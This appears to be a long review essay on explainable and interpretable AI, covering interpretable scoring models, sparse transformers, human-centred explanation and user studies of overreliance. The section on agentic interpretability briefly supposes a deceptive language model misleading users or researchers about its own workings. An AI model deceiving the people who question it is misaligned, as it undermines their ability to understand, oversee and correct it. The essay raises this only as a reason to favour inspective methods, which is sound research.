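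Two models can agree closely without using the same information, as with the bank's postcodes. American courts use a secret scoring tool called COMPAS to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the linear model gave weight to race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race, so the linear model could give weight to race even if COMPAS did not use it.

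The argument works against explanations that imitate the model, but it doesn't cover every explanation. "With low debt, this applicant would have got the loan" is exactly true of the four-case loan model above, although it leaves out most of what that model does. Rudin objects to such counterfactuals for a different reason. A loan officer may know something that isn't in the application, perhaps that the applicant is about to start a better-paid job, and the counterfactual doesn't show how much that should count. If the officer could read the model's rule, she could see whether it already included income and with what weight.

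Whether an imperfect explanation is acceptable depends on what people use it for. A developer who uses LIME to look for faults can check each suspicion against the model, so explanations that are wrong one time in ten may still be useful. A loan officer deciding on an application usually has no way to check the explanation. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on past loans without any explanation, so people can distrust the explanation and still have reason to trust the black box, although Rudin says they can't. Her case is much stronger if an interpretable model would predict equally well, because the bank would then gain nothing by using a black box whose explanations contain errors.

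### Scores, curves and rules

Rudin's example of a points-based score estimates the risk that someone released from prison will be arrested within three years. A person gets one point for at least two prior arrests, another for a longer arrest record, one for any prior arrest under a local ordinance, and one for being 18 to 24 at release. Being 40 or older takes a point off.

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
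| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Someone released at 22 with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 1 + 1 = 2, which means a risk of 73.1%. With the same record at 45, the score is 1 − 1 = 0 and the risk is 26.9%. The percentages follow the formula

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score − 1)))

so each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7. A judge can do the sum in her head, and can see that the score ignores the seriousness of the current crime. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin thinks many judges may not know that. The score looks like an expert's rule of thumb, but an algorithm called RiskSLIM chose the items and points from data, using only whole numbers between −10 and 10.

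A points system treats everyone aged 18 to 24 alike. A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces the points with curves. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, give its formula as

*F*(*x*) = *f*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

where *f*₀ is a constant and each other *f* is a curve, learned from data, for one feature. A reader can see the whole effect of a feature on the total in one graph. This also means that the effect of debt cannot depend on anything else, so a plain GAM can't reproduce the loan model, in which high debt adds more risk for someone who has missed a payment. A later version adds terms for pairs of features, *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ). The refused applicant's risk is then

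0.30 + 0.20 (high debt) + 0.10 (missed payment) + 0.20 (both together) = 0.80

These four numbers reproduce all four cases in the loan model exactly.

The bank's decisions also fit in a short decision tree. If the applicant has not missed a payment, approve the loan. If she has, check her debt, and refuse only if it is high. A rule list is a similar model in which each rule applies only if the earlier ones did not. Rudin gives one that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The CORELS algorithm found this list by minimising

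share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Older methods add conditions one at a time and may end up with 200 when five would be enough. Finding the best possible list is much harder, but CORELS found it in under a minute on data from Broward County, Florida.

### How often a simple model is accurate enough

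On the Broward County data, the three rules had similar rates of true and false positives and negatives to COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. A longer questionnaire is also more likely to contain a mistake. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error. But this comparison is weak evidence about complex machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin thinks COMPAS would count as interpretable if its owner published it, so the result is better evidence against secrecy than against complexity.

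Rudin's other two comparisons are more relevant. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret the results, they found problems in the data and false assumptions about how it was generated, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. Their most accurate models were simple and used meaningful features. In 2018, FICO ran a competition that required entrants to build a black-box model to predict credit default and then explain the model. She reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on FICO's data, and an additive model she helped build won a prize.

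The FICO result is directly relevant to the bank's choice, but Rudin develops interpretable models and took part in both projects, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. She also limits her claim mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and debt.

Rudin explains these results with the idea of a Rashomon set, which contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. In symbols, a model *f* belongs to the set if

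error(*f*) ≤ error(best model) + ε

where ε is the margin. Suppose one model is right about 800 of 1,000 past loans and another about 805. That difference could easily be chance, so the data give the bank little reason to prefer either. If many varied models are this close to the best, at least one of them is probably simple. Rudin suspects that such sets are often large, because very different algorithms often reach similar accuracy on the same data. This makes her claim plausible, but a large set need not contain a simple model, and finding one can take a lot of computation.

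A small change in the data could lead the bank to choose a different, equally accurate rule and refuse different people. An applicant may understand the rule behind her refusal and still not know why the bank chose it over one that would have led to her acceptance.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid black boxes whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She also proposes a weaker rule, which would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would test case by case her claim that interpretable models can be as accurate, though a company that profits from a secret model has little incentive to try hard to build its replacement.

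### The asthma patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) gives the best-known example of an interpretable model exposing a danger. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a rule-based model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying.

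Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked. A hospital that treated these patients as low-risk and sent them home would have put them in great danger. The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it might have learned this pattern and others that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model with pairwise terms on the data. It also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see it in the model's graphs and correct it by hand.

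Accuracy tests would not have caught the fault, because the test patients had received the same special care. Changing the asthma entry in the neural network's input could have revealed it, but only if somebody had thought to try. With the additive model, doctors can look through all the graphs without suspecting anything beforehand. They still need to know enough medicine to recognise a dangerous pattern, and in one experiment, seeing a simple model's workings made people worse at spotting its mistakes.

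### Where readable rules run out

Lipton's warning about size also applies here, since few people could follow a tree with hundreds of branches. Even a short rule can be hard to understand if it depends on an obscure feature. If the bank refuses anyone with a credit score below 620, the rule takes one line, but the applicant still doesn't know how the credit agency calculated her score.

The approach is also much less useful for language models. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin herself, wrote in 2026 that interpretable models are preferable where feasible, but that large language models and many others "lack known interpretable-by-design formulations". They accept that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for these models.

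### Building readability into neural networks

Some researchers try to make neural networks easier to read by limiting their connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

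The researchers then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as many components as they could while keeping performance at a set level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well. In the quotation task, one neuron detected the opening mark and another recorded whether it was single or double. An attention component then copied that information to the end of the text.

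Another circuit tracked how deeply brackets were nested by averaging over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model misjudge the depth, and it did. The same trick worked on ordinary models of similar ability, so the finding was not limited to sparse models.

These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most advanced ones. Each of the three circuits they studied closely also took about a day of a researcher's time. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) adds that large parts of these small models' computation remain uninterpreted.

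Researchers still have to extract a circuit from a sparse network because they can't read the network as a whole, and the circuit is a separate explanation that can be wrong. Drori (*Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, 2026) trained similar models and again found that sparse ones usually had smaller circuits. But the extraction method also found a circuit of about 30 components for a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when".

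In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori extracted circuits using only prompts in which the names had different genders. When both names had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the circuits gave it one near 0. They had apparently learned to pick the pronoun opposite to the second name's gender. Drori blames the extraction method, not necessarily sparse training. He set removed components to zero, whereas OpenAI had used their average values, and he accepts that averages might have given more faithful circuits.

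Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing tasks beforehand. They removed one weight at a time, had a language model describe the passages where this changed the predictions most, and tested the description on new text. About 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model passed, and about 10% in one of Drori's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training therefore helps a good deal, but most of the nonzero weights still had no reliable short description. The descriptions that passed cover when a weight matters but don't fully explain what it does.

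In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. Only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main processing block could be active at once. They had a language model describe a neuron from the text that activated it most, then use the description to predict whether the neuron would respond to other text. These predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The ordinary model needed only an eighth as many neurons in each block. Both models had five layers and were trained on simple children's stories, so the result may not hold for larger models.

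Other designs leave most of the network as it is and make the last step readable. Rudin describes an image classifier that compares parts of a photograph, such as a bird's head or throat, with typical parts from its training images. It then adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to Steerling-8B, a language model built by the company Guide Labs. They labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts and placed a layer of concepts just before the output. The score for each possible word is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and from a remainder that covers whatever the concepts miss. By the company's own measurements, the model came within about 10% of the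 average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

This model is the most direct challenge so far to the view that nobody knows how to build a readable large language model. Gao, Meng and colleagues would probably count it as intrinsically interpretable, because they require only that the readable parts lie on the path to the output, so that changing them changes the output. But the concept layer holds only 4% of the model's parameters. The part that determines which concepts apply is still a large transformer, and nobody could check its calculations by hand, as a judge can with the five-item risk score.

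## The case for starting from the person who asks

A complete record of how a program reached its output isn't always an explanation people can use. Expert systems, the rule-based programs of the 1970s and 1980s, could print every step of their reasoning. Preece and colleagues recall that even developers often found these traces hard to interpret, and that end users could make little sense of them because human experts didn't reason that way.

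Some researchers conclude that work on explanation should begin with the person who wants the explanation. In *Human-centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan and Riedl (2020) ask "explainable to whom?" The engineer of a self-driving car and its passenger need to know different things. Ehsan and Riedl think an explanation does not have to describe exactly how a model works, as long as it gives people useful information they can understand.

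Miller makes the fullest case in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He complains that most researchers rely on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation, although the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what a layperson will find useful. In a talk summarised in *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), he compares these researchers to programmers who design software for themselves instead of for its users.

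### How people explain things to each other

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He found that when people ask why something happened, they usually mean why it happened instead of some other outcome, which he calls the foil. Someone who asks why a program labelled a picture as a spider may mean "instead of a beetle", in which case the answer is that the animal has eight legs while beetles have six.

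A single refusal can have more than one true explanation, depending on whom the refused applicant compares herself with. If she asks why the bank refused her but gave a loan to a neighbour with equally high debts, the answer is that she has missed a payment. If she asks why it refused her but gave a loan to her brother, who has also missed a payment but has low debts, the answer is that her debts are high.

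The foil plays the same role as the reference person in a Shapley calculation. With the neighbour as the reference, the calculation attributes the whole difference in risk to the missed payment, and with the brother, it attributes it all to debt. Here the applicant's question determines the reference, whereas the choice looks arbitrary when a developer has to make it in advance.

Miller cites an experiment that supports this account of how people think about causes. Participants watched two balls collide while a device tracked their eyes. When they had to judge what would have happened without the collision, they looked along the path the ball would have taken.

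People also expect an explanation to give only one or two causes. The causes of any physical event go back to the Big Bang, yet most adults can explain to a child why a ball stops bouncing. The causes of the refusal include the bank's limit of 0.60 and every loan in the training data, but the applicant doesn't want to hear them all. Miller warns that cognitive biases influence which causes people select.

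He also found that people prefer causes to probabilities. If the bank told the applicant that 80% of people like her default, she would still want to know why. Miller accepts that likelihood matters, but people find a statistical pattern unsatisfying unless a cause explains it. Finally, explanation is social, in that people explain in conversation and adjust what they say to what they think the listener already believes.

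Most of this evidence concerns people explaining things to other people. Miller extends it to AI by citing an argument that people attribute human traits to artificial agents and so expect the same kind of explanation from them. That is plausible, but his survey didn't test it. The finding about contrast has some direct support. Liao and Varshney, in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe an experiment with a model that predicted reoffending and treated similar people of different races differently. Contrastive explanations revealed this problem better than general descriptions of the model.

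### A bank of questions

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) turned the idea into a practical tool in *Questioning the AI*. (This Miller is Sarah Miller of IBM, not the author of the survey.) They listed the existing types of explanation, worked out which questions each could answer, and then asked 20 designers of AI products at IBM what their users wanted to know. Their question bank has more than 50 questions in nine categories. The table below gives a lending example for each category, with the kinds of answer that Liao and Varshney recommend.

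| Category | Example from lending | What could answer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How | How does the model score applicants in general? | Rules, a decision tree or the most important features overall |
| Why | Why is this applicant's risk 0.80? | Feature attribution, or similar past cases |
| Why not | Why didn't the bank approve her? | The features that separate her from approved applicants |
| How to be that | What would get her approved? | A counterfactual explanation |
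| How to still be this | What could change without reversing the refusal? | Ranges or rules that guarantee the same result |
| What if | What would her risk be with lower debts? | A new score for the altered input |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong? | Accuracy figures and the uncertainty of each prediction |
| Data | Whose loans did the bank train it on? | A description of the training data and its gaps |
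| Output | What should the officer do with the score? | A statement of what the score covers and how to use it |

An account of how the model works, however faithful, would not answer the questions about performance, data and output.

The interviews produced 170 questions from users, and 124 of them fitted the nine categories. The rest included questions about how the system would change over time, what its terms meant and what had happened to other users. "Why" questions ranked near the top and came up for every product, often after a surprising result. Designers complained that the available methods answered "why" questions but not "why not" questions. One had used LIME on a model that predicted clothing sales. LIME could show that an item would sell badly because it was boot cut, but not whether a skinny cut would have sold.

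Designers mentioned only three counterfactual questions, which seems to count against Wachter and colleagues' enthusiasm for counterfactuals. But many of the products were for professionals such as doctors and supply-chain managers, who have less reason than a refused applicant to ask how to reverse a decision. Liao and colleagues also suggest that people might ask for counterfactual explanations more often if they knew about them.

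Designers repeatedly ranked performance at the bottom, because they thought lay users would struggle with the figures. One called a 67% confidence score "a stupid and hard to use metric". Yet Liao and Varshney report that in experiments, showing the uncertainty of each prediction did more than explaining the prediction to help people judge when to rely on a model. So people don't always ask the questions whose answers would help them most. The interviews also recorded what designers at one company believed about their users, so the question bank lists likely questions but doesn't measure how common each one is.

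*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) describes a design process built around the question bank. A team collects its users' questions, chooses explanation methods to match, and evaluates the finished design against the same questions. The paper demonstrates the process on one system for predicting adverse events in healthcare. The demonstration shows that a team can follow the process, but not that it produces better explanations than other processes.

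### Three answers to one refusal

The question bank helps a team decide what to tell each person, but the answers also need to agree with one another and with the model. Preece and colleagues propose a single explanation with three linked layers, so that each person can take what they need from it.

The traceability layer ties the explanation to the model's internal states and is mainly for developers and theorists. The justification layer builds on it by relating inputs to outputs in terms that users can follow. The assurance layer, which is for users and people concerned with fairness, connects the justification to the policies the system must obey. In the paper's example, a system identifies animals in wildlife photographs. Its traceability layer is a saliency map for the label "gorilla", and its justification layer names the gorilla's features in the highlighted area. The assurance layer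 shows that the system doesn't mistake people for gorillas.

The links are meant to keep the justification from being a story made up afterwards. But Preece and colleagues don't explain how to build or check the links, and they support their proposal with only this one illustration and no experiment.

Both ideas apply to the loan model. Suppose its training data include 50 past borrowers with high debts and a missed payment, 40 of whom defaulted.

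The applicant should get an answer like this, along with anything else the law requires: "We refused your application because you have high debts and have also missed a payment. We would have approved it if only one of these had been true. You can't undo the missed payment, but this model would approve you if your debts were low. The model uses no other information about you." The last sentence belongs to the assurance layer, and only someone who has seen the rule can confirm it.

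The bank should tell the loan officer: "The model puts this applicant's risk at 0.80, and our limit is 0.60. Of 50 past borrowers with high debts and a missed payment, 40 defaulted, so the true rate for this group is probably between 67% and 89%. The model doesn't take into account why she missed the payment or whether her income is about to rise. If you have good evidence about either, you might override the score." Giving these probabilities doesn't conflict with Miller's finding, because the officer is asking how far to trust a number, not why something happened.

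The answer for the developer is "The risk is 0.30, plus 0.20 for high debt, plus 0.10 for a missed payment, plus another 0.20 when both are present. Without that last term, the risk would be exactly 0.60 and the bank would approve the loan. The term is based on only 50 borrowers, all approved by the bank, so it should be tested on newer data." The applicant's version would not help him test the model, and she would get little from his.

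These three answers agree because they come from one readable rule. If the bank used a large neural network, somebody would have to show that the sentence given to the applicant followed from what the network computed.

### Explanation as a conversation

A written answer can't respond to the applicant's next question. Most explanations are still of this kind, according to earlier reviews cited in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles on user studies. However, more researchers are now trying interactive designs.

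In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) argue that timing, tone and what the user has already heard are part of an explanation. They imagine Margaret, aged 72, whose medication app advises her to discuss something with her doctor. When she asks what caused the warning, she gets a list that includes an average blood pressure of 142/91 and an "adherence score" of 61%. The list is accurate, but it confuses her and she doesn't mention it at her next appointment. Mathur and Desai suggest the app could spread the information over several turns and invite questions. They call their paper a provocation. Its scenarios, which draw on earlier studies, illustrate the problem but don't test the solution.

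Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, argue for agentic interpretability, which they define as a conversation of several turns in which a language model takes the initiative in helping someone understand it. The model does this by keeping track of what the person knows and where they are confused. They contrast this approach with "inspective" methods, which examine the model's internals.

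Researchers have already taught chess grandmasters new concepts from the program AlphaZero. Kim and colleagues imagine a version that could talk to a player, set puzzles slightly beyond the player's ability and answer questions about them. They also imagine researchers questioning a model while disabling or amplifying parts of it. A deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers could see inside it.

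Such conversations would be hard to evaluate. The user's replies shape the explanation, so no two people receive the same one and controlled comparisons are difficult. As one solution, Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether people can predict the model afterwards. If the model's true output for a new case *x* is *f*(*x*) and the person predicts *ĉ*, the test counts how often

*ĉ* = *f*(*x*)

If the loan officer comes away believing that the bank refuses everyone with high debts, she will be right about three of the four possible applicants but wrong about the one with high debts and no missed payment. The test can therefore show that she was misinformed even though the conversation satisfied her. It works only if the cases are well chosen. To reveal a hidden reliance on postcodes, for example, the test would need applicants with high debts and good postcodes.

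Kim and colleagues accept that models often don't know why they behave as they do. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly said it had done addition by carrying the one, and giving the same explanation more patiently, or adapting it better to the user, would not have made it correct. Kim and colleagues also concede that a deceptive model could mislead its user, so inspective methods may suit high-stakes safety work better.

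### Whether a useful explanation must be true

The main objection to starting from the listener is that an explanation can suit the listener and still be false. Ehsan and Riedl's own experiments show how. They trained an agent to play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. The agent saw a 7-by-7 patch of the screen around the frog and used a table of learned values to choose each move. Sixty people gave more than 2,000 spoken explanations of moves in the game, and a neural network learned from these to produce what a human player might have said. Ehsan and Riedl call the results rationales, and acknowledge that the method gives up an accurate view of the agent's decision-making for speed.

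One version of the network used the same patch of screen as the agent. Another used the whole screen, so its rationales could mention things that had played no part in the agent's choice. Its rationale for one move to the right was that the frog would have more time to react to cars from either side, but the agent's table of values contains no such plan. In the user study, participants generally preferred detailed rationales, which the whole-screen version was designed to produce. The studies measured what people thought of the rationales, such as how human they seemed and how much confidence they gave, but did not test whether they were true of the agent.

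People may not notice when an explanation is empty. Liao and Varshney cite a study of a nutrition recommender in which explanations with no useful information produced about as much trust as real ones. Conversation may make empty explanations even harder to notice. In another of Mathur and Desai's scenarios, a travel assistant tells a man that it chose a destination because he had mentioned his child and his love of the outdoors. He cannot tell whether these facts affected the choice or the assistant came up with the reason afterwards.

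Defenders of the approach can reply that an explanation must be faithful to the model but that, as Margaret's blood pressure figures show, faithfulness alone isn't enough. On this view, researchers first establish what is true of the model, then use the listener's question to choose which of those truths to tell her. Preece and colleagues link their layers for this purpose, and Miller also holds that truth matters in explanation. Liao, Gruen and Miller say that describing the model's logic is necessary but not enough to satisfy users.

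This is a good reply to the objection that fitting an explanation to its listener makes it false. It is weaker against explanations that are true but selective. In Martens and colleagues' example, a bank tells a woman about her income but not that it would have approved a man. Letting the applicant choose the foil would help. If she can ask whether the bank would have approved a man with the same file, the bank can't avoid the subject by choosing a different comparison. She would still have to think of the question and get a truthful answer.

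Liao and Varshney argue that whether an explanation has to be faithful depends on the user's goal. Someone diagnosing a fault may need the actual chain of causes, while someone who only wants to predict what a model will do may manage with an approximate rule or a few similar cases. They think even explanations learned entirely from human ones, like the Frogger rationales, could help laypeople who want a rough sense of whether a prediction is valid. But they add that developers must tell people the limits of approximate explanations, and that nobody has a principled way to identify those limits.

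The case for starting from the person who asks is most convincing when that person can check the answer herself. Liao, Gruen and Miller interviewed a designer who worked on a tool that supports treatment decisions by showing doctors relevant statements from published papers, much as a doctor would search for evidence. A doctor can read the papers and judge the recommendation on its merits, even if those statements had little to do with how the model produced it. She doesn't need to know what the model computed to decide whether to rely on that one answer, though she would need to know it to predict where the model will fail next.

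The loan officer can't check the model's answer this way, because nobody can look up whether an applicant will default. A plausible reason for the score gives her nothing to verify, so she needs either a faithful explanation or good figures on how often the model is right. The applicant's need is stricter. Any explanation she acts on has to be true of the model, because the model will score her again.

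## Whether explanations help people make better decisions

A bank that gives its loan officer an explanation with each of a model's recommendations wants her to accept the good recommendations and overrule the bad ones. But the explanations may make her more likely to accept all of them. Accepting a model's output when it is wrong is called overreliance, and many studies of explanations cannot detect it because they only ask people how much they trust the model.

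### Trust can rise while decisions get worse

Suppose the officer decides 100 applications with the help of a model that recommends the right decision on 80 of them. The table gives invented results for her decisions without explanations and with each of two kinds of explanation.

| | Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
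| No explanation | 60 | 8 | 72 |
| First kind of explanation | 68 | 18 | 70 |
| Second kind of explanation | 76 | 18 | 78 |
| Bank always follows the model | 80 | 20 | 80 |

With the first kind, she accepts 86 recommendations instead of 68 and would probably say she trusts the model more, but she makes two more mistakes. With the second kind, she makes six fewer mistakes, which would look like a success in a study that measured only her accuracy. But she catches only two of the model's 20 errors, and the bank would do better using the model alone. To find this out, researchers have to count right and wrong recommendations separately and compare the person's results with the model's own.

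Much early research left out the second comparison. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight studies in which explanations raised people's accuracy, but people with the model's help did not beat the model alone in any of them. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time unaided and 75% of the time with help, while the model alone was right 87% of the time. The explanations may have raised accuracy simply by persuading people to defer to the model.

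### Explanations that persuade when the model is wrong

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the model was about as accurate as people, so that participants could not do well just by following it. They recruited 1,626 people online. Some judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative, with help from a model that was right on 84% of them. Others answered 20 questions from the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right on 65% of them. Participants earned a bonus for each correct answer.

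Some participants worked alone. The rest saw the model's recommendation and its confidence, and most of them also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words chosen by LIME or a phrase chosen by one of the researchers. For the law questions, it was a short argument that the researchers adapted from a preparation book or wrote themselves.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Seeing the model's recommendation and confidence figure raised this to 89%, better than either the person or the model alone. Adding LIME's highlights for the recommended answer gave 88%, not significantly different. In the other two tasks, people also gained from the model's help but not measurably from its explanations. Explanations by the researchers did no better than LIME's.

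The averages combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But when the model was wrong about a book review, people who saw LIME's highlights did 5% better than those who saw only the model's confidence. Most people working alone had judged those reviews correctly, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the model less. Explanations don't always increase overreliance, and the effect may depend on how easily people can see the model's errors for themselves.

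Participants' opinions were a poor guide to whether explanations improved their decisions. On the law questions, 63% of one group that saw explanations found the model's assistance useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

### Seeing how a simple model works

LIME only approximates a model, so its explanations might have failed because they were inaccurate. Showing people the model's own rule, as Rudin recommends, avoids this problem. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested that approach in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*.

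Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with the help of a linear model. Some saw a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. For each model, half saw the weights and half saw only the prediction. All four groups saw the same prediction for nearly every apartment, so any difference in their estimates had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

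People who saw the weights of the two-input model were clearly the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they had understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. Following the predictions more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who saw the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who didn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with prices scaled down to the American average. The published test statistics imply a modest effect of about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and a third in the second.

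In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they heard about the model and then revised their estimates, and the gap disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the display of weights had given people so much to read that they overlooked the odd combination of rooms, and that pricing the apartment first had made them notice it. They tested this in the fourth experiment by warning half the participants that an apartment was unusual. Among participants who got no warning, those who saw the weights again corrected the model less than those who didn't. The warning led both groups to correct the model more, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

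This is good evidence against the assumption that a person who can read a model's rule will catch its mistakes, though it comes from one kind of model and from laypeople paid a flat fee. Reading a rule still seems to help people looking for errors in the model, more than it helps people working through one case after another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the misleading apartments after seeing from the model's weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. Caruana's team found the asthma pattern in much the same way, by examining the whole model for faults.

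The third experiment also used a measure called weight of advice, which takes account of what people believed beforehand:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $900,000, sees a prediction of $1,300,000 and settles on $1,100,000 has moved $200,000 of the $400,000 towards the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. Without the first estimate, a researcher can't tell whether someone who ends up close to the model was persuaded by it or already agreed. The weight of advice was about the same for the readable two-input model and the eight-input black box. It also didn't differ significantly when the researchers attributed the black box's predictions to a human expert.

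### Making people think, and making answers easy to check

People may overrely on models because checking each explanation takes effort. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to get people to make that effort. They showed participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained how each would affect the meal's carbohydrate and flavour. It identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals.

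Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation right away. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first, which the researchers call cognitive forcing. Depending on the design, they chose their own answer before seeing the AI's, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to ask for it. The analysis covered 199 people.

| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
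| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. It also didn't improve overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the averages in the table imply that when it was right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time if they had to think first and about 72% of the time if they saw its answer at once. People who had to think first apparently rejected some of the AI's correct suggestions, which offset their gains on its mistakes.

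Participants who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A bank that chose the design its officers preferred might therefore choose the one that misled them most. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing made people who enjoy demanding mental work significantly better at the whole task, which included finding the best replacement. Other participants improved significantly only at finding the ingredient to remove.

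In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) made explanations easier to check. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain by getting it right. In many earlier studies, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so participants had little reason to check. An explanation should reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

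In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, seeing the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers. In large mazes, which took a long time to solve, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall.

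Further studies supported the argument about effort. When the AI gave its path in words ("left, up, right, up"), people accepted more wrong answers than when it highlighted the path, and about as many as when it gave no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, participants accepted no wrong answers, though only 15 people saw this version. Participants who worked at both pay rates accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

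These are the clearest results in favour of explanations, but the maze explanation was unusual because it proved the answer. Anyone who follows an unbroken path to an exit knows that the exit is right, even if the AI found it by some other method. The loan officer can't confirm a prediction this way. But if an explanation mentions a missed payment, she can check the applicant's file for it, so explanations could help her catch mistakes in the data more than mistakes in the prediction.

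### Tests with professionals

Most of these participants were laypeople doing unfamiliar tasks, so professionals might use explanations better. Chen and Talwalkar describe a study in which fraud analysts at the financial company Feedzai reviewed real online purchases whose outcomes were already known. The analysts saw either the model's prediction alone or the prediction with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or Tree Interpreter. None of the explanations improved their decisions. The study is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded evaluation, in which real users do their real task. It is perhaps the nearest equivalent to testing the loan officer.

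In another study by the same group, participants did a simplified version of matching conference submissions with suitable reviewers. Most of those who saw highlights from standard explanation methods thought they were helpful, but they made worse decisions than people without highlights. The researchers then highlighted sentences in the paper that resembled sentences in the reviewer's profile. Participants did better with these than with the standard highlights or none. The new highlights showed people evidence relevant to the task and didn't explain the model.

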